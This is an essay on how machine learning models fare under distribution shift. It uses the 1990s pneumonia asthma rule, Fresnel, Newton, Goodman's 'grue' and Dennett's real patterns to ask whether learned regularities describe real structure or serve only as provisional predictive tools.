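# Learned regularities under distribution shift: true structure or provisional predictive tools?

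## What a model learns from data and what a distribution shift changes

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as the text of an email or a patient's test results, and returns an output, such as the label "spam" or a probability of death. The model predicts using learned regularities, which are dependences between inputs and outputs that hold in the examples. Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution that produced those examples and the one that produces the data people later use the model on. A regularity that predicted well before a shift may fail after it, which gives an old dispute in the philosophy of science practical importance. Realists hold that a theory's success in prediction is a reason to believe that it describes its subject as it really is, while instrumentalists hold that success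 shows only that the theory is a good tool for prediction.

### Training and held-out error

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, set out the standard account of how training works. A developer collects pairs, each an input X with its correct label Y, and assumes that they are random draws from one probability distribution P, the training distribution. The developer also chooses a set F of candidate functions, such as all the functions a neural network of a given size can compute with different weights. Training then searches F for a function whose outputs agree with the labels. For a neural network, the program computes the network's outputs on some examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats. This procedure selects a function for its low error on the examples, and no step tests why an input goes with its label.

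Low error on the training examples is weak evidence even about new cases of the same sort. If F is rich enough, it contains a function that fits almost any sample, including one with no pattern in it. A deep neural network trained on white noise, as Grote and colleagues point out, will fit its training sample beautifully and then fail on the next one. Developers therefore set part of the data aside, choose the function on the rest, and measure its error on the part they held out. Provided that nobody used this part to choose the function, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) limits how misleading the measurement can be:

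Probability( |held-out error − err_P(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)

Here N is the number of held-out cases and err_P(f) is the probability that the function f mislabels a new case from P. With 4,352 held-out cases, as in the pneumonia study below, the chance that the measured error is off by more than three percentage points is under one in a thousand.

That strong guarantee applies only to err_P. Suppose a hospital in another country produces its cases from a different distribution Q. The error there, err_Q(f), is the probability of a wrong label under Q, and the held-out sample contains no draws from Q. Even with unlimited cases from P, which would determine err_P exactly, err_Q could be anywhere between 0 and 1 unless some further assumption ties Q to P. Inputs from P are called in distribution, and those from Q are called out of distribution.

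### Three kinds of shift

The distribution of inputs and outputs together splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the input. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a developer trains a model on a city dealer's stock to estimate a car's resale price from its age and mileage, and a rural dealer then uses it on older cars with more miles on them. Cars of the same age and mileage fetch the same price in both places, so a function that matched the true relation everywhere would still work for the rural dealer. But a trained model matches that relation closely only for cars similar to those in its training data, and most of the rural cars are not.

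In other cases, called label shift, the frequency of outcomes P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Influenza produces the same symptoms in January and July but is far rarer in July. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without it do. If 20% of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If 2% have it in summer, the probability falls to about 14%. A model that learned the winter figure will raise far too many false alarms in summer.

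The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that P(Y|X) differs even where the inputs look the same. This is called concept shift. For example, a model that predicts driving time from the hour of departure may become inaccurate after the city opens a bridge. Grote and colleagues describe a medical case in which the virus behind COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to detect because the incoming data may look normal, and the change shows up when the outcomes arrive.

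Some shifts happen independently of the model, as the mutation did. Others happen because people use the model and thereby change what it was predicting, which is called performativity. A well-known example of a relation that would change in this way comes from medicine.

### The pneumonia study

Many patients with pneumonia recover at home, where treatment is cheaper and carries less risk of a hospital infection. In the mid-1990s, a University of Pittsburgh project sought a model that could distinguish these patients from those who needed a hospital bed. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 findings from around the time of admission, including any history of asthma, and stated whether the patient died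 in hospital, as about 11% did. The team trained the models on a random 70% of the records and tested them on the rest. With each of the eight methods, fewer than 1.5% of patients had died among the 30% or so that the model rated safest.

The random split put patients from the same hospitals and months, treated under the same habits of care, in both the training and test sets, so the test measured only in-distribution error.

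*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the methods in detail, a program that produced readable if-then rules. Neither of these papers prints the rule that made the study famous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports it, and Caruana had worked on the original project. The program had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Doctors believe these patients are at higher risk, so hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

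Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one of its two datasets, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the findings. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a bad outcome above a random patient without one. The team still judged the networks too risky to try on patients and went forward with logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change its sign. Caruana and colleagues say that asthma alone would not have ruled out the networks, since the problem could have been repaired in several ways. The team worried about what else the networks had learned that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home.

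Researchers in the 1990s knew about this gap. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model trained only on inpatients has learned to predict a low risk of death *in hospital*. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption needed to use such a model for admission decisions: patients who very rarely die when treated in hospital would also very rarely die at home. They could not test it by sending patients home at random, because that would be unethical. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a follow-up by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), used 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home, and counted severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes alongside death. It still relied on a version of this assumption, because 132 of the 394 test patients whom the best network would have sent home had been in hospital,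 and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

A small calculation shows what happens if the rule itself decides who is admitted. Every number in this table is invented.

| Who decides | Patients | Care | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (old policy) | 1,000 with asthma | Intensive care | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Doctors (old policy) | 9,000 without asthma | Hospital ward | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) |
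| The rule (new policy) | 1,000 with asthma | Home | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) |
| The rule (new policy) | 9,000 without asthma | Hospital ward | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) |

Under the old policy the rule is perfectly calibrated, and any held-out sample from those years would confirm it. Under the new policy five times as many patients with asthma die as it predicts. The patients are the same in both halves of the table, so P(X) has not moved. What has moved is the relation between asthma and death, and writing in the treatment t, which the model never saw, shows why:

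P(death | asthma) = Σₜ P(death | asthma, t) · P(t | asthma)

The chance of dying under a given treatment stays the same, 5% in intensive care and 25% at home. Only P(t | asthma), the hospital's policy, has changed. The learned figure of 5% depended on that policy, which was not among the model's inputs. Retraining on the new records would not solve the problem either. The model would learn that asthma is dangerous, the hospital would admit these patients to intensive care again, their death rate would fall back to 5%, and the next round of training would restore the old rule.

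*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) predicts that if a hospital had used an uninspected model, patients with asthma would have had lower priority for admission and more of them would have died. No hospital tested this prediction.

### Three questions about the asthma rule

The asthma rule doesn't fit well as either meaningful structure or a superficial correlation, because that choice combines three questions with different answers. People often retell the case as a warning about models that learn something unreal, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) uses it to introduce methods for checking whether a model has captured "meaningful structure or is merely exploiting superficial correlations".

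The regularity was in the data. The rule learner and logistic regression both found it in the 1990s. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found it again in the 14,199 records using a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate curve for each finding plus a few terms for pairs of findings. Agreement between the methods shows that the pattern was not a quirk of one algorithm, but all three could still have picked up a quirk of the records.

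The link between asthma and lower risk probably reflects a real mechanism, in which asthma prompts doctors to give care that saves lives. The asthma itself does not protect the lungs. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that a variable for admission to intensive care would have let a model show the whole chain, from asthma through intensive care to lower risk. The 46 findings included no such variable, so the explanation rests on what clinicians know about hospital practice, not on the records. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing additive models like this one, accordingly offers this explanation only as a possibility.

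The mechanism also determines which uses of the model make sense. According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), the model's predictions didn't address what its users wanted to know, which was what would happen if they sent a patient home. On this view, changing the asthma weight by hand corrects only one effect of a mismatch that affects the whole model. This is a good objection to the repair, since Caruana and colleagues themselves found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause. The objection is less fair if it implies that nobody noticed the mismatch, because the 1997 paper openly stated its assumption.

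Anyone can inspect the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model to see whether they compute with the regularity, but nobody checked the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule learner had found the pattern, then "certainly" the networks had too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the corresponding claim about chest pain and heart disease is a belief formed long afterwards. The inference is plausible, but a network could have reached much the same predictions through correlated findings such as wheezing, which was one of the 46 inputs. A repair that changed only the asthma input would then have missed part of the problem.

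On a realist reading, the rule's success with thousands of unseen patients is evidence of something real behind the records. In this case, patients with asthma got care that kept them alive. The rule described that structure incompletely, and the remedy is a model that also represents the treatment.

An instrumentalist treats the rule as a tool for predicting deaths among patients who receive the usual hospital care. On this view, the rule's success is no reason to believe any explanation of why those patients survive. If the rule fails under a new admission policy, someone has used it outside the conditions in which it had been shown to work.

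Under either reading, the rule should not decide admissions, but it need not be discarded. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurance but unfit for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get, and for that purpose the low figure for asthma is correct. This supports provisional reliance, which means using a regularity within a stated scope, with checks and a condition for withdrawing it. The insurer would use the rule only for hospitals that still send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and would regularly compare predicted and actual deaths in that group. It would withdraw the rule as soon as those hospitals changed whom they admit, without waiting for a change in the number of deaths.

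## Realism and instrumentalism, about theories and about trained models

The realist and instrumentalist readings of the asthma rule come from a dispute about scientific theories. That dispute is mostly about things nobody can observe, such as the ether that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Distribution shift involves things that can be observed but have not been yet, such as deaths among patients treated under the new policy. The dispute still matters when someone extrapolates, because a person who believes in a mechanism behind the data has a reason to expect the same behaviour wherever that mechanism operates. A person who believes only that the rule fits the data needs some other reason.

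### Duhem and van Fraassen

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, gave instrumentalism its classic statement in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He held that a physical theory is a set of mathematical propositions, derived from a few principles, that represents many experimental laws as simply and exactly as possible. It does not explain what lies behind appearances. But he also thought that as a theory improves, it comes closer to a "natural classification" that reflects real relations among things. In his view, nothing persuades people of this more than a correct prediction of something nobody had seen. One of his examples was Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson derived from it the seemingly absurd consequence that the shadow of a small disc has a bright spot at its centre, and François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Duhem denied that physics could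 prove a classification natural, but someone who agreed with him would still extrapolate a good theory with some confidence.

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) defends constructive empiricism. Van Fraassen agrees with realists that claims about electrons are literally true or false, but he holds that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. This means that everything the theory implies about observable things and events is true, including future events and events nobody has observed. Empirical adequacy is a much stronger claim than a good fit to the data so far. A low error on the training distribution P supports a belief about new cases from P, but an empirically adequate model would also have to be right about the other hospital's distribution Q.

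### Successful theories that were false

Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, tested that argument against history by listing twelve theories that scientists once found successful but whose central terms, as far as anyone now knows, refer to nothing. They include the phlogiston theory of combustion, the caloric theory of heat as a fluid, and theories of the optical ether. Ether theories accounted for reflection, refraction and polarisation, and one of them predicted Fresnel's bright spot.

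Laudan also gave examples of unsuccessful theories about real things. The theory that continents move did badly for about thirty years before geologists accepted a heavily modified version. Eighteenth-century atomic chemistry did so badly that most chemists gave it up. Continents move and atoms exist, so a theory's poor record doesn't prove that what it describes isn't real.

Realists usually claim only that theories are approximately true, and Laudan complained that none of them had defined approximate truth in a way that would explain why theories succeed. If a theory is approximately true when it implies many more true sentences than false ones, every sentence scientists have tested could still be false, because they have tested only a small selection. Similarly, a trained model that is right about 95% of inputs can still be wrong about every patient from one hospital that supplies 5%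 of the inputs.

Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg replied in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) that a theory might be approximately true even though its central terms do not refer. Other realists give credit only to some parts of a successful theory. Laudan had anticipated this move and objected that if tests confirm only parts of a theory, its deepest claims may be untested, and those were the claims realists most wanted to defend.

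In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), P. Kyle Stanford made the argument from unconceived alternatives, which focuses on theorists rather than their theories. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argued from nineteenth-century work on inheritance that they often had not. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each overlooked alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that later biologists took up. Stanford inferred that today's theorists are probably overlooking some too.

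### Structural realism

John Worrall brought structural realism into the modern debate in 1989 to take account of both the success of science and its history of overturned theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*. Structural realists believe in the relations that a successful theory describes, but not in the entities it names.

Worrall's main example was Fresnel's account of how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether. He considered separately the light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, and the light that vibrates within that plane. Leaving signs aside, the reflected amplitude as a fraction of the incoming amplitude is:

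At right angles to the plane: sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Within the plane: tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the material, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The square of each fraction gives the share of energy reflected. For light that strikes ordinary glass at 45°, r is about 28°, and the glass reflects 9.2% of the first kind of light and 0.8% of the second. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory later replaced the elastic solid with electric and magnetic fields. Physicists now read the amplitudes as field strengths, but the equations and percentages are the same, so Fresnel was right about how the quantities depend on one another even though he was wrong about what vibrates.

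Physicists might keep old equations only because they are convenient, so the structural realist must show that the retained structure represents the same reality in both theories, as Stemeroff (2022) notes. Worrall acknowledged that Fresnel's equations were unusual in surviving intact. Old equations more often survive only as approximations to the new ones under special conditions, and Newton's mechanics is the best-known case.

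### Newton's mechanics at high speed

Newton's mechanics gives the momentum of a body as mass times velocity, mv. Einstein's special relativity gives it as mv / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At low speeds, the two formulas agree so closely that no ordinary measurement could distinguish them.

| Speed | Example | How far Newton's value falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 250 metres per second | An airliner | Less than one part in a trillion |
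| 30 kilometres per second | The Earth in its orbit | About five parts in a billion |
| 10% of the speed of light | A fast electron | 0.5% |
| 90% of the speed of light | A faster electron | 56% |

The failure can be drastic. Newton's formula for kinetic energy predicts that an electron accelerated from rest through a million volts will travel at almost twice the speed of light. It actually travels at about 94% of the speed of light.

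Suppose that a physicist in 1850 had asked whether Newton's laws would hold at half the speed of light. A realist who took the laws to be simply true would have wrongly said yes. A realist of the kind Laudan criticised would have said that the laws were approximately true and that any successor would contain them as a limiting case. That prediction was correct, but it did not include the range of speeds over which the approximation would hold. A structural realist would have made much the same prediction about the equations, also without specifying a range.

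A constructive empiricist who accepted the theory as empirically adequate would also have been wrong, because Newton's theory mispredicts the observable readings of instruments that time fast electrons. Suspending belief in gravitational forces or absolute space would not have prevented this mistake. Duhem, who regarded every physical law as approximate and provisional, would have been more careful, and someone persuaded by Stanford's argument would have expected the theory to fail somewhere. But neither could have said that the failure would depend on speed rather than temperature or size. Physicists learned that from a conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electrodynamics, which had strong evidence of its own.

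### Whether the dispute makes a practical difference

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), suggested that realists and instrumentalists disagree only about preferred ways of speaking. Both use Newton's mechanics to design a bridge and relativity to design a particle accelerator, and both would change theories if the evidence changed.

Stanford replies that realists and instrumentalists will behave differently before the evidence changes. Both now treat Newton's mechanics as an instrument, reliable where it has succeeded and not to be trusted elsewhere. Instrumentalists take the same attitude to today's best theories. They expect these theories to fail when scientists extend them to new domains, so they look for alternatives while the theories still work. In *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference* (2015), Stanford adds that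 people who expect further upheavals in science should put more money into work that departs from the prevailing theory.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's career shows the risks of both trusting and distrusting a theory in new cases. In 1846 he assumed that Newton's law held in the outer solar system, where Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and calculated where an unseen planet must be to cause this. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position, a discovery that an astronomer who distrusted every extension of Newton's theory might have missed. In 1859 Le Verrier reasoned the same way about a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915, but an astronomer who trusted every extension of Newton's theory would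 have kept looking for Vulcan.

Stanford is right that expectations affect conduct, but they do not follow strictly from the labels "realist" and "instrumentalist". A realist who believes that a theory is only approximately true can also look for its limits. Duhem, in *German Science* (1915), rejected relativity partly because it overturned common-sense ideas of space and time. In a hospital, a realist would put more effort into finding out why patients with asthma survive, since that knowledge would carry over to a new policy, while Stanford's instrumentalist would put more into rival models and checks for the failure she expects.

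### Predictions without a theory

Older instrumentalists had to explain why the success of a theory about particles and forces did not oblige anyone to believe in them. Trained models remove that difficulty, because there may be no theory to believe. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call the output of such models "naked predictions", meaning numbers without any account of what exists or how it behaves. They imagine a Newton who has astronomical data and a learning algorithm but no law of gravity. If he inspected the trained model, he would probably find a tangle of numerical relationships instead of the inverse-square law. The tangle might run to hundreds of pages, and only the machine could use it.

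Hooker and Hooker see a serious challenge to realism in the idea that science might need nothing beyond such predictions. They test this idea by considering what an interpretable theory might add. For example, a physicist can apply the law of gravity to another solar system immediately. They reply, on the anti-realist's behalf, that the input-output relationships in that system would serve just as well. But this reply assumes that someone already knows those relationships. If all the data come from our own solar system, nobody does, and the law supplies them. Hooker and Hooker also claim that, with enough data, a learning algorithm will predict as accurately as any model could. This claim has a similar limit, because more data from P need not reduce the error on Q.

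Hooker and Hooker do leave one doubt open. In some systems, a tiny difference can abruptly change the kind of behaviour the system is capable of. They suspect that a computer's rounding errors would prevent a learning algorithm from detecting such differences, though they do not regard the argument as final. They remain realists because they think understanding what exists is valuable in itself. Distribution shift offers realists a more practical argument, which Hooker and Hooker largely give up by assuming that the relevant inputs and outputs are always available.

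In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini instead compare trained models to phenomenological models, which physicists fit to measurements without deriving them from a theory. People who build either kind start from measurements, choose a convenient mathematical form, adjust it until it fits, and aim to predict rather than explain. They claim the two kinds are similar, not identical, and limit the comparison to how people build them. Scientists still need to know their subject to use such a model.

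Their contrasting case is a standard model of epidemics, which sorts people into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, then:

di/dt = βsi − γi

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and γ is the rate at which they recover or die. With invented values of 0.3 and 0.1 a day, infections grow by about 20% a day at the start, when almost everyone is susceptible and s is close to 1. If a lockdown then cuts contacts by three quarters, β falls to 0.075, which is below γ, and infections should shrink from the first day. An epidemiologist can work this out before anyone has tried a lockdown, but only if β stands for something real that depends on contacts. A curve fitted to past case numbers may predict next week's cases equally well, but it contains no quantity to change when contacts change.

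### Between a tool and a true description

A model fitted to data may still capture real structure. Johannes Kepler fitted ellipses to Tycho Brahe's measurements, and the planets do move in very nearly elliptical orbits. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses this history to argue that understanding comes in degrees. Brahe could predict a planet's position by interpolating between his records. Kepler could derive it from a geometrical model, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss could explain why the force weakens that way, because a field that spreads evenly from a point through three-dimensional space would do the same.

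On Freeborn's definition, a system understands a property of its subject if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without merely memorising examples. Suitable principles must connect the model's terms to the subject, and the system must be able to derive the property, at least approximately, from the model. Freeborn argues that deep neural networks often do this by tracking real regularities, but that they fall short of scientific understanding. Their internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the subject, they do not explicitly reduce its regularities to deeper ones, and they rely on many local fragments where a scientist would want a few general principles. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He supports it with cases from geometry, algebra and games, and says that large language models would need separate treatment.

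A simple network shows how a fragment can be accurate in one place and useless in another. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. As Freeborn explains, such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a straight-line function within each. Suppose a network of this kind learns the kinetic energy of a one-kilogram ball, ½v², from speeds of up to 10 metres per second. With enough short straight pieces it can follow the curve as closely as desired over that range, but beyond the last piece it continues in a straight line. If that line has the slope of the true curve at 10 metres per second, the network will predict 150 joules at 20 metres per second, where the true figure is 200, and the error grows at higher speeds. A network given the square of the speed as its input could get every speed right with a single straight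 line. How far a regularity extends can therefore depend on whether the model represents its subject in the right variables.

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that scientists can learn from trained models in the way they learn from toy models, which are very simple and known to be false. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a checkerboard on which each piece moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated even when the preference for similar neighbours is mild. No real city is like this, since moving house costs money and racism is not only a matter of private preference. But the model supports the modest claim that mild preferences make a city susceptible to segregation. To draw such a claim from the model, a researcher needs a key to translate facts about the model into claims about its subject.

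Sullivan applies this to a network that classifies photographs of moles. The network processes resized images as grids of colour values, which do not resemble a mole on someone's skin. With the right key, its output can still support the claim that certain differences in pigment may be signs of melanoma. She accepts that for some models nobody knows the right key. If researchers could choose the key freely after seeing the results, almost any accurate model would represent almost anything. They need evidence from outside the model to settle which key is right. Sullivan thinks that until they have it, most models show only how something could work.

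Sullivan counts using a model on data unlike its training data as another idealisation, because the user pretends that the new cases are like the old ones. On one account she discusses, this pretence is harmless if it distorts only things that do not affect the outcome. A hospital that used the asthma rule to send patients home would be pretending that their treatment had stayed the same, although their survival depends on that treatment. Sullivan leaves for later work a full theory of when idealisations fail, but to apply this test the user must still identify what has changed and whether it matters.

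### Opaque models and readable ones

In *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, Williams and Drayson argue that the distinction between realism and instrumentalism is independent of the distinction between modelling a mechanism and modelling only the behaviour it produces. Some researchers use Bayesian models, which update the probability of a hypothesis as evidence arrives, to describe only how a person's judgements depend on what the person perceives. Others claim that the brain itself carries out something like these calculations. Williams and Drayson observe that philosophers tend to call the first approach instrumentalist and the second realist. It is similarly tempting to treat any opaque model as a mere instrument and any model with a known mechanism as a description of reality.

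A model may describe only inputs and outputs, or also the process between them. Whether to believe the description is a separate question. On Williams and Drayson's account, a realist believes in whatever is indispensable to a good explanation, and that principle doesn't require a mechanism. Leaving out the mechanism makes a description incomplete, but it doesn't make it false. Conversely, a scientist can describe neural processes in detail and hold only that the brain behaves *as if* it were making inferences.

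Some philosophers object that only mechanisms explain, so a model of inputs and outputs gives a realist nothing to believe in. Williams and Drayson reply that science has many good explanations that don't describe mechanisms. For example, biologists explain that some cicadas emerge after a prime number of years because such cycles seldom coincide with those of other species. They can accept this explanation without knowing how a cicada tracks the years.

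A trained model raises the separate questions of what it computes and what in the world makes its predictions come true, which people tend to conflate in the cognitive case. Anyone could read the asthma rule and see exactly what it computed, but this did not show that asthma protects the lungs. A doctor who fully understood the rule could still treat it as an instrument. By contrast, an opaque network might have learned that patients who breathe very fast are more likely to die. Researchers could establish that it responds to breathing rate by varying that input and observing the output, and they could learn from physiology that fast breathing is often a sign of failing lungs. They would then have grounds for realism about that regularity without examining the network's weights.

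Opacity still matters because it makes evidence harder to get. A realist has to be able to say what she believes. If nobody can state which regularity a network uses, she has no definite claim to believe, even if the network has a good accuracy score.

### Different attitudes to different regularities

Nobody has to choose one attitude for a whole model. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records makes this easy to see. Without its terms for pairs of findings, it has the form:

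log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(chest pain) + …

Each f is a separate curve or number that the program learned. One can believe that the rise in risk with age reflects the declining reserves of an ageing body, which would affect a patient in any hospital or home. One can also use the asthma term purely as an instrument, valid while hospitals keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care. Both terms are in the same equation, and the program learned them from the same records.

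In this case, the evidence for treating the terms differently has to come from physiology and from what doctors know about admissions. The model's accuracy cannot provide it, because a held-out test measures the error of the whole sum and does not score each term separately. Laudan's warning about partial confirmation therefore applies directly.

Pruning seems to identify the parts of a network that its accuracy depends on. Researchers remove many of a trained network's parameters and often retrain what is left. Votsis, in *Machine Learning, Interpretability and the Scientific Realism Debate*, reports results in which networks cut to less than 10–20% of their original size were at least as accurate as before. A realist can say that the original network contained some truth along with needless complexity. An anti-realist can answer that the original was just as successful, so success was no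 sign of truth. Accuracy cannot settle the dispute if researchers measured it on data like the training data. If a network was trained on data from one hospital, a parameter that makes no difference there might matter in another, and a shortcut could survive pruning because it predicts so well in the first.

Stanford raises a further difficulty for anyone who believes in only some parts of a theory. The parts that deserved belief are much easier to pick out once historians know which ones survived. Laudan recalls that Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. A hospital can guard against such hindsight by writing down which terms it expects to hold, and why, before it changes its admission policy. It might name age, only to find that the relation between age and death changes as well, perhaps because doctors had been giving older patients less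 intensive care all along. The hospital would then know that it had mistaken another effect of its own practices for a fact about ageing.

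## Predictive patterns: real ones, artefacts and shortcuts

A hospital that writes down in advance which terms of its model should hold is guessing which regularities will continue. Its records cannot show whether the guess is right, because two regularities can fit every past case and still give different predictions for the next one. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed this with an invented colour word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

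### Goodman's riddle

Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green before some future time, say the start of 2050, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far was green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims predict different colours for an emerald dug up in 2051. Almost everyone expects it to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation. He called "green" projectible, meaning that its observed cases support claims about unobserved ones, and denied that "grue" is. As Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Goodman thereby named the solution without saying what it is.

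Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced another word, "bleen", for things that are blue before t or green after it. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue before t and bleen after", so to them *our* word would be the one that mentions a date. The same reply works if someone objects that "grue" is built out of simpler words. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that people have long relied on it in their predictions and explanations. He called this entrenchment, and it may be an accident of history.

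W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that evolution gave people a sense of which things are alike, because animals that noticed properties worth tracking survived more often. This sense is a reasonable starting point, but Quine expected mature sciences to replace it bit by bit with whatever classifications worked best. His argument offers little help with pixel values or laboratory records, which our ancestors never had to deal with. When several rules fit the data equally well, a neural network's architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns. Engineers chose that architecture and procedure largely because they had worked on earlier data, which is much closer to entrenchment than to evolution.

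The simpler-sounding rule is not always right either. The pneumonia records fit both "asthma lowers the risk of death" and "asthma lowers the risk of death until the hospital stops sending these patients to intensive care, and raises it after that". The longer rule resembles "grue", with a change of policy in place of the date. But the doctors would have chosen it, because they had a reason to expect the effect to reverse when the policy changed, whereas nobody has a reason to expect a switch in 2050.

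### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett's paper *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test for whether a pattern is in the data. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) use it to analyse trained models in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*. Dennett printed six frames of 900 black and white dots. Each can be said to show the same five evenly spaced black bars, with a different amount of stray dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. A shorter message would describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. If no description is shorter than the list, the frame is random.

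How much a sender saves depends on how many dots are out of place. If a share p of the dots has been flipped at random, the shortest code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)] bits

plus a small fixed cost for describing the bars.

| Share of dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

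When a quarter of the dots are wrong, describing the image as bars plus a list of errors is still shorter than listing every dot, so the bars are a real pattern by Dennett's test. The saving disappears when half the dots are wrong. The test therefore allows a real pattern to have many exceptions, which makes it suitable for medical records and photographs.

Pizzochero and Ratti describe training a model as a search for real patterns, since a trained model gives a compact rule for getting from inputs to labels. But the model can be larger than the set of labels it was trained on. Labels marking 32,000 images as "cancer" or "no cancer" take up 32,000 bits, and a network with ten million weights takes up far more. Such a network doesn't compress its training labels, but it can become a compression when it is used on enough new images, because the weights stay the same size while the number of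 bits it saves grows with each image it gets right.

Compressing past data does not solve Goodman's riddle either. Someone who speaks the language of "grue" and "bleen" can describe all the emeralds seen so far as briefly as anyone else. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore added a requirement to Dennett's: a real pattern must also be projectible, meaning that information about one part of it can be used to calculate something about other parts. Ladyman and Ross are structural realists, and they hold that patterns passing such a test are what fundamentally exists. Their requirement excludes patterns that merely summarise a finished list, but it sets no minimum for how far beyond the list a pattern must reach, which is what matters to anyone using a model after a shift.

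### Patterns that are real only of the data source

Pathologists stain tissue slices with dye before examining them, and some laboratories stain them darker than others. Suppose a cancer centre stains its slides dark and 80% of them contain cancer, while another hospital stains its slides pale and 20% contain cancer. If each supplies half the slides, half of all the slides contain cancer, and recording whether each slide contains cancer takes one bit. Using the rule "dark slides usually contain cancer" reduces this to about 0.72 bits per slide, which saves about 2,800 bits over 10,000 slides.

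The staining pattern is therefore real by Dennett's test. It also supports good predictions about next month's slides from the same two hospitals, so it is projectible over that range. Then a third hospital, which stains its slides dark, adopts the model. Only 20% of its slides contain cancer. The old rule, which saved space on the first 10,000 slides, now needs about 1.92 bits per slide, nearly twice as many as a plain list of the labels.

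There was nothing imaginary about the pattern. The cancer centre really did use more dye, and its patients really did have more cancer. But this was a fact about two hospitals, and a model that relied on it would have learned little about tumours. Pizzochero and Ratti make room for this by dividing the real patterns in a hospital's images in two:

patterns in the hospital's images = patterns specific to that hospital ∪ patterns shared with the other hospital

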